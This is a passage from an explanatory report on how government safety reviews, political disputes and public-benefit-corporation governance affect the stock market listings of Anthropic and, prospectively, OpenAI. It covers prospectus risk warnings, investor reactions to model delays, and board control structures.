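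Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with visas for its staff as possible consequences. It didn't name Trump, and it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy.

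Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", but Reuters ties this warning to the Pentagon dispute and to Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models. Nolan adds that the dispute might lead customers to delay buying, decide against it or demand extra protections in their contracts. Neither account gives a figure for sales lost to the June directive.

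Anthropic's published results give a rough idea of the directive's effect. Fable 5, which had topped every major benchmark according to The Next Web, was off the market for the last 18 days of the second quarter, a fifth of the period. Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, and its first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. The directive may have slowed its growth, but it did no obvious damage to these totals. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so customers had little time to become dependent on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models.

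Anthropic probably lost more existing business because of the Pentagon dispute. Within days of the directive, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told the magazine that there is definitely regulatory risk.

The disclosed risks did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. Demand raised the price to $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported. Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares, while existing shareholders sold 24 million. The risks may still have lowered the price, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without the company's disputes in Washington.

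### How much of this applies to OpenAI

OpenAI's own warnings are still confidential. The company could face the same framework and, in principle, the same kind of export-control order, so both risks would probably appear in its S-1 in some form. Anthropic's warnings about political retaliation apply less directly because OpenAI is on better terms with the administration. OpenAI's investors might worry instead about that relationship worsening or a different administration taking office.

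OpenAI also has an actual event to describe, the 13-day preview. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as possible when it knew the misuse had already happened. After that case, OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to write only that the government "may" ask the company to limit a release. By 2027 the revenue lost to the preview will probably be too small to matter, but the preview will still be a useful example of what officials can ask for.

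If OpenAI goes public, outsiders will be able to check how seriously it took the review. OpenAI submitted its first draft registration statement before the limited preview and, under the rules that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes, would have to publish every draft. Readers could then compare the drafts to see whether and when OpenAI added a warning about government review, and what the warning said. SEC letters released after the offering could also show whether the regulator asked about the review.

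### Why a review could help a listing

The worst outcome for an investor is what happened to Anthropic in June, when the government acted against a model that customers were already using. A review before launch makes this less likely, because officials can raise objections before anyone depends on the product. Investors might reasonably prefer a predictable 30-day wait to a small chance of suddenly losing a flagship model, and banks and hospitals that buy AI models might too.

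A review offers investors little reassurance at present because it commits the government to very little. Officials have not promised to leave a reviewed model unrestricted, and the White House denies giving permission at all. OpenAI could therefore tell investors that the government had tested a model, but not that the government would let it stay on the market. A published standard, with some assurance for models that met it, would be much more reassuring in a prospectus.

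Review might also protect large companies from smaller ones. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, summarises the usual suspicion that rules often help incumbents, and that big companies have long lobbied for rules too complicated for new competitors. OpenAI can send experts to Washington for weeks, but a firm with 50 employees would struggle to do the same. If the smaller firm's review took longer, its model could lose most of its time as a leading product.

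Whether this happens depends on how the rules are designed. A June proposal by Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers whose models needed more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and which also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a rule would burden the largest companies and exempt their smaller challengers. The August framework has no known exemption for small developers.

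Anthropic asked for stricter rules while it was preparing to sell shares. Days after its draft S-1 went to the SEC, it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Newcomer rejects the cynical reading that Anthropic expected to cope with such rules better than its rivals, and points to the company's long record of concern about safety. The S-1 gives Newcomer's view some support. In it, Anthropic told investors that tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries, so its request for such rules is hard to explain by commercial reasons alone.

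### Whether shareholders would resist delays

Sharma, who advises on AI standards, describes the situation that worries critics of listed AI companies. A company has promised customers a model and reserved the computing capacity, but its safety team asks for more time. The sales team wants to launch, and the finance chief sees that a delay would make the company miss its quarterly target. If the company is listed, missing the target would lower its share price within hours, and so reduce the value of the shares that many employees hold.

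Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the morning it announced a six-week training delay, 11 days after its stock market debut. But investors may have been buying because of weekend rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also affected a model that was months from sale. A hold on a finished product just before the end of a quarter would be a harder test of investors' tolerance for delays.

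Anthropic delayed training on its own a month after filing its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Either Anthropic understated in the filing what it was prepared to do, as he suspected, or it thought a six-week delay would do it little harm. It had enough money to wait, with $131 billion on hand before the IPO by Mowshowitz's count.

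OpenAI would find a delay harder to finance. Sharma proposes that before approving any launch, a board ask its finance chief to calculate the effect of a 90-day delay. At its projected 2026 rate, OpenAI would burn about $11 billion in 90 days, as much as it had received from its private round by December. A delay would not cause all of that spending, but OpenAI would have to cover it without the new model's revenue. OpenAI faces this pressure whether or not it is listed. A private company that has to raise money from investors every few months may be less free to wait than a listed one with a large cash reserve, so a successful IPO could make OpenAI more willing to accept delays.

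Shareholders may also react differently depending on who ordered the delay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June, distinguishes a government shutdown of a model already on sale from a company's pause of its next one. Management can blame the government for a shutdown but has to defend its own pause. A voluntary review falls in between, because officials request it and directors choose to agree. A listed company therefore has a reason to prefer compulsory rules that also bind its competitors. Amodei's essay of 30 November called for mandatory testing by the government or organisations it licensed, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

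### What public benefit corporation status changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against the company's purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted in its S-1 that commercial goals and competition also influence its safety decisions.

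This status lets directors accept a costly delay but doesn't require them to. The practical difference from an ordinary company is fairly small, because courts seldom overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and any board could argue that a disaster would hurt shareholders more than a late launch.

Listing would let smaller shareholders sue to enforce OpenAI's balancing duty. Delaware requires shareholders of a private public benefit corporation to hold at least 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which would cost about $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A fund could easily meet that threshold, whether it thought OpenAI had given up too much profit or launched a model too soon. People who own no shares could not sue under this rule, even if the company's purpose was to benefit them.

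The power to choose directors probably matters more than the duty they owe. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the board. To enforce the trust's terms, outside shareholders must together hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge and able to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Anthropic warned investors that voting shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Shareholders who disliked a delay could sell their shares, but would have little chance of voting out the directors responsible.

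PitchBook (2026) contrasts OpenAI's more complicated structure with Anthropic's single company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Delaware's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that included a rule that the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit can also halt a model's release.

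If those terms remain in force after the listing, OpenAI's board could accept a government review on safety grounds without weighing the lost revenue. It is less clear how the terms would apply if the board accepted a delay mainly to stay on good terms with officials.
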